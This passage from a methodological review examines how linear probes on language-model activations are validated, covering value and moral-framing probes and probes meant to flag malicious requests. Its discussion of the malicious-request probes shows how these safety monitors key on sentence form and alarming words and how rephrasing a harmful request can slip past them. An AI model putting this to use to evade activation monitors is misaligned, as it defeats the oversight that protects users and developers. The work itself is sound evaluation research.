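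*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control, grouping activations by their position in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed, which happens more often with activations from earlier positions. One control gives each position a random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison for moral reasoning, but without a control probe. Their models tended to weigh consequences at the third of four steps, so the step number alone partly predicts which ethical theory is in use. The probes' predictions were 16.8% to 22.2% closer to the labels than a baseline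 using only the step number, as measured by KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

Value datasets also differ in size from Hewitt and Liang's, which had about 950,000 training words. Their dataset had far more distinct words than the 1,024 numbers in an ELMo activation, so a linear probe could not memorise them all. A value dataset may have 32 key verbs and activations of 4,096 numbers. Cover's result implies that a linear probe can fit any labelling of those 32 verbs, and it will probably do well on the control if the verbs are easy to read from the activations. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that high-dimensional activations let linear probes score well on random tasks. The finding that linear probes are selective may therefore not apply to value datasets, and holding out verbs is likely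 to help more than simplifying the probe.

With few groups, the result also depends on which label each group is randomly assigned. Four templates allow only six balanced labellings, so a researcher can run all six. For scenarios or verbs, repeating the control with about 20 random assignments shows how much the result varies.

### Cues that need no memorising

A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the target property, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode it. Suppose a dataset has 100 key verbs, and the 50 violent ones always describe wrong acts while the others never do. A probe that detects only violence scores 100% on the real labels. On the control, where each verb has a random label, violence does not predict the label, so a probe too simple to memorise 100 verbs scores about 50%. Its selectivity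 is therefore about 50 points, the most that a balanced task allows. Its description length is also short, because a few examples are enough to learn the pattern. If the model learned during training which verbs are violent, the probe will also beat the untrained baseline. The probe passes all these checks because violence is as easy to read from the activations as wrongness would be. Detecting the problem takes other tests, such as comparing the probe with a classifier given only the words.

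In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Qwen3-14B to tell deductive, inductive and abductive problems apart, taking each type from a different benchmark. The probe was 100% accurate in cross-validation, and none of 5,000 random shufflings of the labels matched that accuracy (p < 0.0002). But a probe for the source benchmark was also 100% accurate, since the two sets of labels were identical. When Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response from the activations, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance. They conclude that the probe had detected only format. The regression can't establish this, because removing the source would also remove any linear trace of the reasoning type that coincided with it. To separate the two, each benchmark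 would have to contain all three types of problem.

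## Checking whether the probe relies on wording

To check whether a probe relies on words that correlate with the label, a researcher first trains a lexical baseline, a classifier that uses only the words of each text as input. The researcher then rewrites some texts so that those words no longer correlate with the label, and compares the probe with the baseline on the rewritten texts.

### Fitting lexical baselines

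The simplest baseline is a list of keywords that a person writes by hand. Other baselines learn from the training texts. Naive Bayes counts how often each word occurs in each class and adds up the evidence from the words in a new text:

score = log [P(positive) / P(negative)] + Σ log [P(word | positive) / P(word | negative)]

If "steal" makes up 10 of every 10,000 words in the texts labelled wrong and 1 of every 10,000 in the acceptable ones, each occurrence adds log 10, or about 2.3.

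TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) turns a text into a vector with one number per word. In its basic form, that number is

(occurrences in the text) × log(training texts / training texts that contain the word).

With 1,000 training texts, TF-IDF gives a weight of 0 to a word that occurs in all of them and 4.6 per occurrence to a word that occurs in ten. A logistic regression on these vectors is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, with weighted word counts in place of activations. Naive Bayes and TF-IDF can also count pairs of adjacent words or short strings of characters.

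The baseline needs to be trained and tested on the same texts as the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* makes this comparison on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts. Both the safe and unsafe prompts use alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" (safe) and "How can I kill a person?" (unsafe). Each test used a type of prompt absent from the training data. The baselines had AUROCs of 0.508 using prompt length, 0.679 using single words, 0.680 using single words and word pairs, and 0.728 using strings of three to five characters. The probes reached 0.878 to 0.931. A researcher should try several baselines and report the best, because a weak baseline makes the probe look better by comparison.

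On benchmarks without this design, word-based classifiers often score much higher. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on data about toxicity and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), it scored between 0.84 and 0.97 at detecting sycophantic responses, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the activation probes.

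A probe can match the baseline's score without using the same words. If the word "steal" appears in a benchmark's description of every wrong act and in no other description, a probe that tracks wrongness and a classifier that counts "steal" will both score 100%, and their scores can't be used to distinguish them.

A probe that beats the baseline may still depend on vocabulary. A TF-IDF baseline learns a separate weight for each word, so if its training texts include "kill" but not "strangle", it has no weight for "strangle". The language model already represents the two words as similar, so a probe that detects only alarming words would respond to both. Training the baseline on more labels helps it catch up. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the baseline's AUROC for toxicity was 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds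 a stronger baseline, a classifier trained on the output of E5, a model that turns whole sentences into vectors.

### Rewriting texts so that cue and concept come apart

The lexical baseline helps to plan the rewriting, because its largest weights show which words predict the label. Suppose the strongest cue for wrongness in a dataset is vocabulary about theft. The check then runs as follows:

1. Write acceptable texts with the cue ("She stole the show at the school play") and wrong texts without it ("He kept the extra £20 the cashier gave him by mistake").
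2. Ask people who haven't seen the intended labels to label the new texts.
3. Run the baseline on them. If it still scores well above 0.5, some cue remains.
4. Run the probe on the same texts, without retraining it, and compare its AUROC with the baseline's.

Deleting the cue words is quicker but harder to interpret. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when highly predictive words were removed. A misplaced threshold can't explain this fall, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Losing the cue should only lower a probe's AUROC to about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe ranked nearly every malicious prompt below nearly every harmless one, so the deletions must have affected it in some other way too. Deletion can also change a prompt's correct label. Without the word "bomb", a request for instructions on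 making a bomb may no longer be malicious.

A probe can also rely on format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to detect whether a prompt is a test of the model or a real user's request. Test prompts usually come in a rigid format such as multiple choice, while users write freely. Devbunova trained a probe on these two kinds of prompt, matched for length, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A language model then rewrote users' requests as benchmark questions, and the probe classified 94.5% of the rewrites as tests. It classified none of the conversational test prompts as tests. The figure for multiple-choice rewrites was initially 55% to 70%, because the rewriting model had sometimes filled in an answer. Removing those answers raised it to 94% or 95%, so rewrites are worth reading for unintended changes before a probe is tested on them.

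Liga and colleagues used a similar swap for moral content. They studied features from sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. In Llama 3.2 1B, they found 91 features with an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. But all the moral prompts ended in "is morally", and the features mostly detected the last word. Ending the neutral prompts with "morally" raised their average to 0.096, and ending the moral prompts with "typically" lowered theirs to 0.007.

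The models still represented whether a phrase concerned morality or another kind of standard, such as etiquette. When the prompt did not include the word "morally", a linear classifier trained on the output of ten attention heads chose the correct standard from five options 83% of the time. The features had failed because of the prompts used to select them, and a probe trained on the same prompts could fail for the same reason.

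### Rule-framed and consequence-framed moral questions

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) trained probes to tell whether a moral question appeals to a rule or to consequences. Of the 1,452 examples, 1,200 come from ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101. A typical rule-framed question is "Given the social rule that [norm], is this action acceptable?" A typical consequence-framed one is "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved, is this action acceptable?" Shi balanced the verdicts across the two framings, so a probe can't use whether an act is acceptable to identify the framing, but it can still do so by recognising the template.

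The main probe was a logistic regression trained on 720 examples, using the last token's activation at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Shi tested it on 240 held-out benchmark examples and on 32 new items, written by hand with phrasings that don't occur in the training data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on benchmark test | Accuracy on new items | New items correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1.000 | 0.594 | 19 of 32 |
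| TF-IDF, single words | 1.000 | 0.500 | 16 of 32 |
| TF-IDF, word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 | 14 of 32 |
| Keyword matching | 0.879 | 0.750 | 24 of 32 |

The probe and a word counter both score perfectly on the benchmark test, so the test can't distinguish between them. On the new items, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the probe's accuracy is about 0.42 to 0.74, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Random guessing would get at least 19 of the 32 items right 19% of the time.

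The probe beats the stronger TF-IDF baseline by 0.094, or three of the 32 items. Shi gives this lead as 0.156, which is the lead over the weaker baseline. Even if the probe correctly classified every item that TF-IDF did, plus three more, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.25. Shi acknowledges that keyword matching did better than the probe, and claims only that the probe generalises beyond the word statistics of its templates. That may be true, but 32 items are too few to establish it. A threshold shift could also account for part of the fall in accuracy, because the scores use the source threshold.

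A template detector would do poorly on the new items because the two framings can start with the same words. In one scenario, a doctor has a single dose of a drug for two patients, a child and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Both versions of the question begin with "Given that". The rule-framed version then states the first-come-first-served rule, while the consequence-framed version cites the 60 or so extra years of life that would be gained by treating the child. Shi found that many of the probe's errors were on items where the two framings started alike.

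The same weakness appeared when Shi trained the probe on all sources except one and tested it on 60 items from the one left out. Accuracy was 1.000 on Social Chemistry 101, 0.900 on Moral Stories, 1.000 on the commonsense part of ETHICS and 0.517 on the deontology part. In the deontology items, both framings begin with "Given that" and an excuse, and only the end of the question differs. Shi reports an average accuracy of 0.967, which excludes these items. Including them lowers the average to 0.854.

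The labels may also be part of the problem. One deontology question labeled consequence-framed is whether "the circumstances make this action acceptable despite the general prohibition", which mentions a rule but no consequences. The three successes are weaker evidence than they look because those sources use similar templates. A TF-IDF baseline might have transferred between them just as well, but Shi doesn't report one for this test.

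ETHICS has caused this problem elsewhere. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained a probe on each of the five parts of ETHICS. The deontology probe partly worked on virtue, but the commonsense probe was close to chance on justice. The researchers had planned to treat uneven transfer as evidence of distinct ethical concepts, reasoning that a generic surface cue would transfer evenly. But cues specific to each part's template would also transfer unevenly, and the researchers later found that the probes depended partly on such cues.

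The new items include ten scenarios where the rule-framed and consequence-framed questions have opposite answers. When Shi steered the model along the framing direction, accuracy rose from 0.400 to 0.700 on the rule-framed questions and stayed at 0.800 on the consequence-framed ones. Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" would have changed answers in both groups.

This rests on only three changed answers, though, and there are signs that steering pushes the model toward "acceptable" however the question is framed. It raised the log-odds of "acceptable" by 2.61 on average even for the consequence-framed questions. As Shi notes, the model may have been too confident about those questions for its answers to flip. The paper also gives conflicting results for what appears to be the same intervention on rule-framed questions about acceptable acts, with the log-odds rising by 2.0 in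 one table and falling by 1.1 in another.

Even a clear steering effect wouldn't show that the direction represents more than wording. Rewriting a consequence-framed question as a rule-framed one shifted the model's answers about as much as steering did, so a direction that represented only the template's words could have the same effect. Shi also found no correlation between the direction and the model's style of reasoning on neutral prompts (r = −0.056).

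### Probes for malicious requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested a more practical use of probes, detecting malicious requests. They used seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their main probe classified the last token's activation at the last layer using a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap. The training data combined ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset with malicious requests from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

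In every model, the probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out items from their training datasets. On two other collections of malicious requests, their accuracy was 0.4% to 43.4% for AdvBench and 0% to 30.5% for HarmBench, where the probe in Gemma 3 27B missed every request. Naive Bayes classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on held-out items from the training datasets, and mostly above 95%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned superficial patterns rather than harmfulness.

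The HarmBench and AdvBench figures can't show whether the direction still separates harmful from harmless requests. Both collections contain only malicious requests, so "accuracy" on them is the detection rate at the source threshold. A rate of 0% could mean that the direction is useless or only that every score has dropped below the threshold. Adding the published rate for harmless data from another source doesn't resolve this. For example, the Gemma probe that missed all of HarmBench also flagged 10.2% of the harmless instructions in Dolly, another dataset. These figures are consistent with an AUROC as low as 0, if every HarmBench request scored below all of Dolly, or as high as 0.898, if every HarmBench request scored just below the threshold and above the other 89.8% of Dolly.

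*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* shows that a probe's direction can still partly separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in new data, even when its threshold misses most of the harmful ones. Its probes, trained on XSTest, had AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench, a benchmark with both toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. But at thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

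Wang and colleagues got better evidence by rewriting malicious requests. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless requests to change the sentence form but not the meaning. They trained each probe on Alpaca and the malicious dataset whose requests they rewrote.

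| Model | Malicious dataset | Accuracy on original data | Harmless rewrites flagged | Flagged after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

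The objection about thresholds does not apply to this comparison, because the probes were tested on versions of their own training dataset, where the threshold had worked almost perfectly. The rewrites and their paraphrases are equally harmless, yet the probes flagged them at very different rates, so sentence form alone was often enough to determine whether a probe called a request malicious.

The probes may still have responded to harm. Suppose a request's sentence form adds 3 to the score, its harmfulness adds 1, and the threshold is 2. A malicious request scores 4, its harmless rewrite 3 and the paraphrase 0. The probe wrongly flags the rewrite but still scores the malicious request higher. Wang and colleagues don't report the AUROC for original requests against their harmless rewrites, which would show whether this happens.

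They also tested only three of the four combinations of harm and sentence form, leaving out malicious requests that GPT-4o had paraphrased. In the invented example, such a request would score 1 and go undetected. The missing combination matters most for a safety monitor, because someone with bad intentions can easily rephrase a request.

Changing the layer or the classifier made little difference. Probes at the first layer were 94% to 98% accurate on held-out items. The last token's activation can hold little about the meaning of the whole request that early in the network, so fairly simple cues must be enough to separate these datasets. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which suggests they relied on alarming words as well as sentence form.

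Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether requests were malicious, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. They infer that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use this understanding. However, they didn't report this test for the harmless rewrites, so the models' answers could rest on some of the same cues that the probes use.

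### Probes that beat the baselines on misleading wording

Some probes do detect more than their lexical baselines. Choo and colleagues trained linear probes to predict what a user's request requires of an AI agent: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. They then tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading wording. One request mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests that the agent must look up live inventory, but the request already includes the number needed.

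In four models, the probes got all three requirements right 20 to 24 percentage points more often than the best of the baselines, which included one based on sentence vectors. Because the requests were chosen for their misleading words, the baselines were bound to do badly, and the probes' lead would probably be smaller on ordinary requests. But if the probes had relied only on the cues the baselines used, they should have done about as badly, so they had learned something more than those cues.

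A probe's lead over a text-only classifier on one test set may not hold on another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the probes' lead over the best text-only classifier was 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest but 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. By contrast, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that its probe did significantly better than a word-statistics classifier on evaluation datasets from outside the training set. Both were trained on the same synthetic conversations.

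For moral verdicts, the corresponding test uses pairs that keep the main verb constant.

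## Testing value probes on new kinds of text

New text can differ from a probe's training data in sentence pattern, level of abstraction, register, language, or the culture whose norms it reflects. Testing small changes before large ones makes sense because a failure is easier to explain when only one thing has changed. Larger changes are closer to the conditions in which someone would use the probe, but they usually alter several things at once.

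| Shift | Train on | Test on | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Three ways of making an act better or worse | A fourth way | Reblitz-Richardson |
| Phrasing | Moral questions from templates | Questions written by hand | Shi |
| Format | Plain sentences | Narrative dilemmas | *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* |
| Field | Rules from some regulatory domains | Rules from another domain | Sadhu and colleagues |
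| Abstraction | General descriptions of a value | Events and decisions | *BACH-V* |
| Register | One-sentence vignettes | Reddit posts | Yu and colleagues |
| Language | English texts | Texts in another language | No test confirmed |
| Culture | Labels from one country | Labels from another country | No test confirmed |

### New constructions

The 200 moral pairs that keep the main verb constant come in four constructions, with 50 pairs each:

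- **Motive:** "He invited the new colleague to lunch to make her feel welcome" (or "unwelcome").
- **Target:** "She offered her warm coat to the shivering child waiting in the rain" (or "the bored heir").
- **Consequence:** "He kept the secret about the surprise to keep his sister safe today" (or "hurt").
- **Role reversal:** "The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent prisoner from prison" (or "guilty").

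Reblitz-Richardson trained linear probes on three constructions and tested them on the fourth, rotating which construction was left out. In the finished OLMo-2 1B model, accuracy averaged 0.848 and ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. Probes tested on new pairs from familiar constructions reached 0.858, so changing the construction lowered accuracy by only 0.01. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words occur, reached 0.598 on the unfamiliar construction. The four constructions share almost no contrast words, so memorising words such as "protect" and "humiliate" would have helped a probe little. Transfer accuracy rose with the model's training, from 0.55 with random weights to about 0.82 after 9,000 steps.

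Reblitz-Richardson treats role reversal as the decisive case, arguing that both versions contain the same components, so a probe that recognised contrast words could not succeed. Single words help least on role reversal (0.57), yet probes trained on the other constructions still reached 0.81. But the published examples don't reverse any roles. One replaces "innocent" with "guilty" and the other replaces "protect" with "expose". A real reversal would be "The teacher protected the boy from the bully" and "The teacher protected the bully from the boy". A bag-of-words classifier must score those two sentences the same.

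Several of the supposedly mild words are also unpleasant, including "humiliate", "hurt" and "unwelcome". The language model represents such words as similar, as it does "kill" and "strangle", so a probe for unpleasant words could transfer between constructions and beat the baseline by a wide margin.

The target pairs are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because "hungry" and "shivering" are unpleasant words that mark the better act, and accuracy was still at least 0.80 on every construction. But a probe for words about need and protection would also fit those pairs. Reblitz-Richardson had already trained a sentiment probe on sentences about "excellent food" and "terrible food", and running it on the moral pairs would be an easy way to test how much of the accuracy sentiment alone can explain.

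The results come from one small model. During early training, accuracy averaged across layers levelled off at about 0.77 on these pairs, compared with 0.96 on the pairs with loaded verbs. Either the model represents the distinction less clearly, or averaging activations over a sentence loses information about how its words combine. Testing a larger model would help separate these explanations, but Reblitz-Richardson has not yet run this probe on the 7B model. Each test construction has only 100 sentences, so an accuracy of 0.81 has a standard error of about four percentage points.

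### Tolerance to noise

Reblitz-Richardson also proposes a measure called critical noise for comparing probes whose accuracy has stopped changing. A probe's critical noise is the lowest σ on a fixed list at which its accuracy falls below 0.6 when random noise with standard deviation σ is added to every number in the test activations.

For a linear probe, the critical noise depends on how far the texts lie from the boundary. If a correctly classified text is at distance m, noise pushes it across the boundary with probability Φ(−m/σ). Suppose every text is at distance 2 and the noise levels are 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. Accuracy is 75% at σ = 3 and 58% at σ = 10, so the critical noise is 10.

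But distances depend on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by eight makes the critical noise eight times larger without separating the classes any better. In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of an activation's numbers rises from about 0.13 in early layers to about 1.0 in late ones. After 36,000 training steps, late layers seemed to tolerate 7.1 times as much noise as early ones. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations in every layer to the same typical size, the ratio fell to about 2. Comparisons between layers should therefore use rescaled activations.

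Critical noise can differ between models even when probe accuracy is nearly the same. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of a partly trained model, one on moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", one on fables and fairy tales, and one on Darwin's writing. Probe accuracy ended between 0.74 and 0.75 in all three. Critical noise, measured on rescaled activations with a continuous noise scale, was 1.37 for the moral statements, 1.75 for the tales and 1.87 for Darwin. The evidence for a difference between the moral statements and the tales is thin, since the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.01 to 0.91.

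Noise tolerance can't replace a test on new text. In a model with 2,048 numbers per activation, the noise vector is about 45σ long, but it typically moves a text only σ towards or away from the boundary because most of the noise points in other directions. If a change of register moved an activation the same 45σ straight towards the boundary, the effect would be about 45 times as large. Researchers would have to compare noise tolerance with accuracy on new data for many probes to find out whether it predicts transfer.

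### From descriptions of a value to events and decisions

General sentences about values such as curiosity or courage are convenient training data because language models can write any number of them. *BACH-V* tests whether probes trained on general descriptions of values also work on concrete situations. It uses six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest.

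For each value, the researchers built the training data in three steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about the value and 400 unrelated ones.
2. A language model explained its understanding of each sentence in up to 80 words.
3. GPT-4o scored each word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind.

The researchers then trained the probe to predict these scores from the activation at each token. They chose the layer using held-out explanations, not the concrete texts.

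The first set of concrete texts described events. GPT-4o wrote some of them, and others came from Wikipedia, Quora and CNN. In one text illustrating curiosity, children find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. The second set was the models' own written analyses of stories, which the researchers treat as reasoning about decisions.

To score the probes, the researchers averaged the token scores in each text and ran all ten probes on the texts for all ten values. They compared the matching probe with the best of the other nine:

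(matching score − highest other score) / matching score

If stories about curiosity average 2.0 on the curiosity probe and 1.5 on the courage probe, and less on the rest, the result is 0.25. The matching probes scored significantly higher in all six models, on descriptions, events and reasoning. A probe for talk about values in general would fail this test. But the test compares averages over sets of texts, and curiosity stories can average higher on the curiosity probe even if many individual courage stories outscore them. An AUROC for each value would be more informative.

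The training data may also have made the task too easy. The prompts required GPT-4o to use the value's name in every relevant sentence and to avoid any reference to the value in the unrelated ones. A probe could therefore learn to detect the word "patriotism" and words that often appear near it. Some of the event stories also contain the names. In the story for courage, a scientist persists out of ego and "not by courage", and the story for rest describes a failing power grid as "not a system at rest". Counting keywords in these stories would show how much the names contribute, and stories that never name the value would give the most useful result.

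The texts about decisions probably discuss values by name, much as the training texts do, because the prompt asked each model to analyse a story "only from the perspective of human-value". A harder test would use activations from an agent's ordinary planning, with no request to talk about values.

GPT-4o wrote the seed sentences, scored the training words and wrote many of the test stories, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's associations. (The paper attributes the explanations to GPT-4o in one place and to each tested model in another.) GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated the events, and their ratings agreed closely with the probes' scores. This makes it less likely that the probes learned associations specific to GPT-4o, but language models may share associations that people don't have.

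*BACH-V* also steers the models along the probes' directions. Steering changed the models' judgments about whether an event related to a value and their choices between two actions, but it had no significant effect on their judgments about the general descriptions. The researchers suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors, but they also note that the models were already nearly certain about almost every description. For events and choices, they had removed the cases where a model was nearly certain.

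The difference in certainty could explain the whole asymmetry. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of "relevant". A judgment at 50% rises to 73%, while one at 99.75% rises only to 99.91%. Comparing changes in log-odds, or choosing descriptions that the models found ambiguous, would make the test fairer. The results on choices could also be misleading, because the prompt for generating the scenarios assigned the value-aligned action to option A. Unless the researchers shuffled the options, steering that made a model more likely to answer "A" in general would look like a change in values.

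### From vignettes to Reddit posts

People rarely write in tidy sentences about a single value. Yu and colleagues took directions from short vignettes and tested them on Reddit posts. They used 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They started with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which GPT-5-mini expanded to a little over 200 per foundation, and human experts reviewed the additions. A typical vignette describes a teen "laughing loudly" at someone fumbling with groceries. The contrasting vignettes describe behavior that breaks social conventions but isn't morally wrong.

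The researchers kept only posts with a single, high-confidence label from a corpus of about 61,000 labelled posts. They measured how far posts about each foundation scored above a non-moral baseline group, using a standardised Wasserstein distance. For two groups of equal size, this means sorting the scores in each group, averaging the gaps between scores of the same rank, and dividing by the standard deviation within the groups. If one group's scores equal the other's plus a constant, the result is d′, the distance between the averages in standard deviations.

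| Base models | Standardised distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, average of five foundations | 0.589 | 0.661 |
| Authority, median of seven models | 0.385 | 0.611 |
| Loyalty, median of seven models | 0.239 | 0.562 |

Across all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the distance ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Qwen2.5 7B had the highest average of the seven base models. Authority was the easiest foundation to detect, and loyalty was the hardest. The directions carry some information over to ordinary writing in every model family tested, but they are poor detectors. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a threshold that flags 5% of baseline posts would catch only about 10% of the posts about authority.

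Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Yu and colleagues used the Reddit labels to choose the best layer for each model and foundation, and considered only layers where the moral posts scored higher. Averaged over the foundations, the direction scored the moral posts lower at 33% of layers in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and at 4% in the instruction-tuned version.

Instruction tuning didn't help every model. At the base model's best layer, it raised the distance for care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B but lowered the distance for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. Using that layer favours the base model, so some of the decline may come from the strongest signal moving to another layer. Either way, a developer who fine-tunes a model should retest the probes.

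The directions also separated some foundations poorly. When Yu and colleagues built directions for pairs of foundations, the distance between posts about loyalty and posts about authority was only 0.06 to 0.27, depending on the model. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.58. Sanctity was easier to distinguish from authority, with a distance of 0.82 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, or an AUROC of about 0.72. A probe may therefore help somewhat in finding posts about sanctity but be almost useless for deciding whether a post concerns loyalty or authority.

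Sentiment could account for part of the result. On an automatic sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the authority vignettes average −0.19 and the social-convention vignettes +0.01, a difference of about one standard deviation. Yu and colleagues point out that a shared negative tone can't explain all five directions, since the loyalty vignettes average +0.21. But the authority direction could still contain a good deal of negative sentiment. If Reddit users write angrily about authority, their tone would raise the score even if the direction didn't detect authority. Comparing posts with similar sentiment would show how much of the separation remains.

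It is hard to say which change caused most of the difficulty. The vignettes average 12 to 15 words and describe someone breaking a norm, while a Reddit post may be long, sarcastic, or full of praise for a loyal friend. Researchers could separate these causes by rewriting the vignettes as informal posts and the posts as plain one-sentence descriptions, then testing all four sets. They should also report the score of a probe trained on the target data.

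### Legal principles and privacy

Legal principles such as free expression and due process would probably be harder to detect than the breaches of written rules that Sadhu and colleagues studied, because a court often has to weigh several principles in one case. A researcher could score court opinions for how much each relied on a given principle, train a probe on the facts of the cases, and test it on cases from another court.

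Such a test could mislead in several ways. If the prompt lists the principles, the probe may detect their names. If the cases are famous, the model may remember the rulings, so the probe could succeed even if the model hasn't recognised the principle in the facts. A direction estimated from only a few dozen landmark cases would also be very uncertain, because each activation contains thousands of numbers. Using obscure cases with invented names would make the model less likely to remember the rulings, and testing on cases from a different court would show whether the probe had learned one court's phrasing. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) studies the related question of where models represent legal factors, the recurring kinds of fact that strengthen one side's case.

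Privacy norms raise a similar problem, because they depend on who receives the information. A nurse may properly share a patient's diagnosis with a doctor, but not with the patient's employer. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) trains a logistic regression at each layer to predict whether a flow of information is appropriate, and scores it by five-fold cross-validation. This is an in-distribution test unless the folds separate different settings. A stricter test would train on medical information and test on school records or bank statements, using the same types of recipient in both.

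### Language and culture

Language and culture need separate tests. Translating a set of American moral judgments into Polish changes the language but keeps the American norms. To change only the norms, researchers can ask people in India to relabel the original English sentences. The text and the model's activations stay the same, so any fall in AUROC must come from the labels.

A brief search found no confirmed test of a moral probe trained in one language and applied in another. Reblitz-Richardson and Yu et al. both used only English texts and left other languages to future work. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) calls it an open question whether a steering vector from English text works when the prompt is in another language. The easiest test would use machine translation, so its design could draw on *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), a study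 of moral-foundations texts across languages. Translations may keep traces of English phrasing, so the test should also include texts written by native speakers.

If a probe trained on English texts scores lower on Hindi texts, the cause may be the model rather than the probe. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) finds that moral values predict models' judgments inconsistently across languages, so the model may represent the same act differently in Hindi and in English. A target-trained probe, here one trained on Hindi texts, would show whether the model lacks the information or the direction learned from English texts fails to capture it.

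Research on culture has mostly focused on changing or training models. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned questions from the World Values Survey into dilemmas and steered three models towards four cultures. They used the survey's two main axes, which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. Steering a model along one axis also moved it along the other, and the two axes are correlated in people's survey answers too. A probe for secular values could also pick up self-expression if its training texts came from a country where the two usually go together, so it would be best to test it on texts from a country where they don't.

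*CALM* (2026) applies linear probes to four value benchmarks and reports consistent results across languages and cultures. It uses a model trained to focus on values and reduce linguistic bias. This may be a promising way to build a detector, but the results are weak evidence of how well a probe on an ordinary model would transfer.

### Tying a value to a style

A researcher can also create a shift on purpose. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave language models examples of a user's choices in which a value always came with the same superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose an AI tool that avoids harm (the value) and adapts to its user (the feature) over one that corrects past errors and never adapts. The test question swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would follow the value or the feature.

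Across nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B, predictions followed the value only 30% of the time. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%. These results come from the models' choices after reading examples in a prompt, not from probes, and the models are no longer current. A probe could in principle detect a value that the model doesn't use in its predictions.

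The design is easy to adapt to probes. In an invented example, a probe learns to separate fairness from loyalty. Fairness adds 0.5 to its score and loyalty subtracts 0.5, while formal style adds 1 and informal style subtracts 1.

| Text | Value | Style | Use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel allotted each applicant an equal amount of time. | fairness | formal | training | 1.5 |
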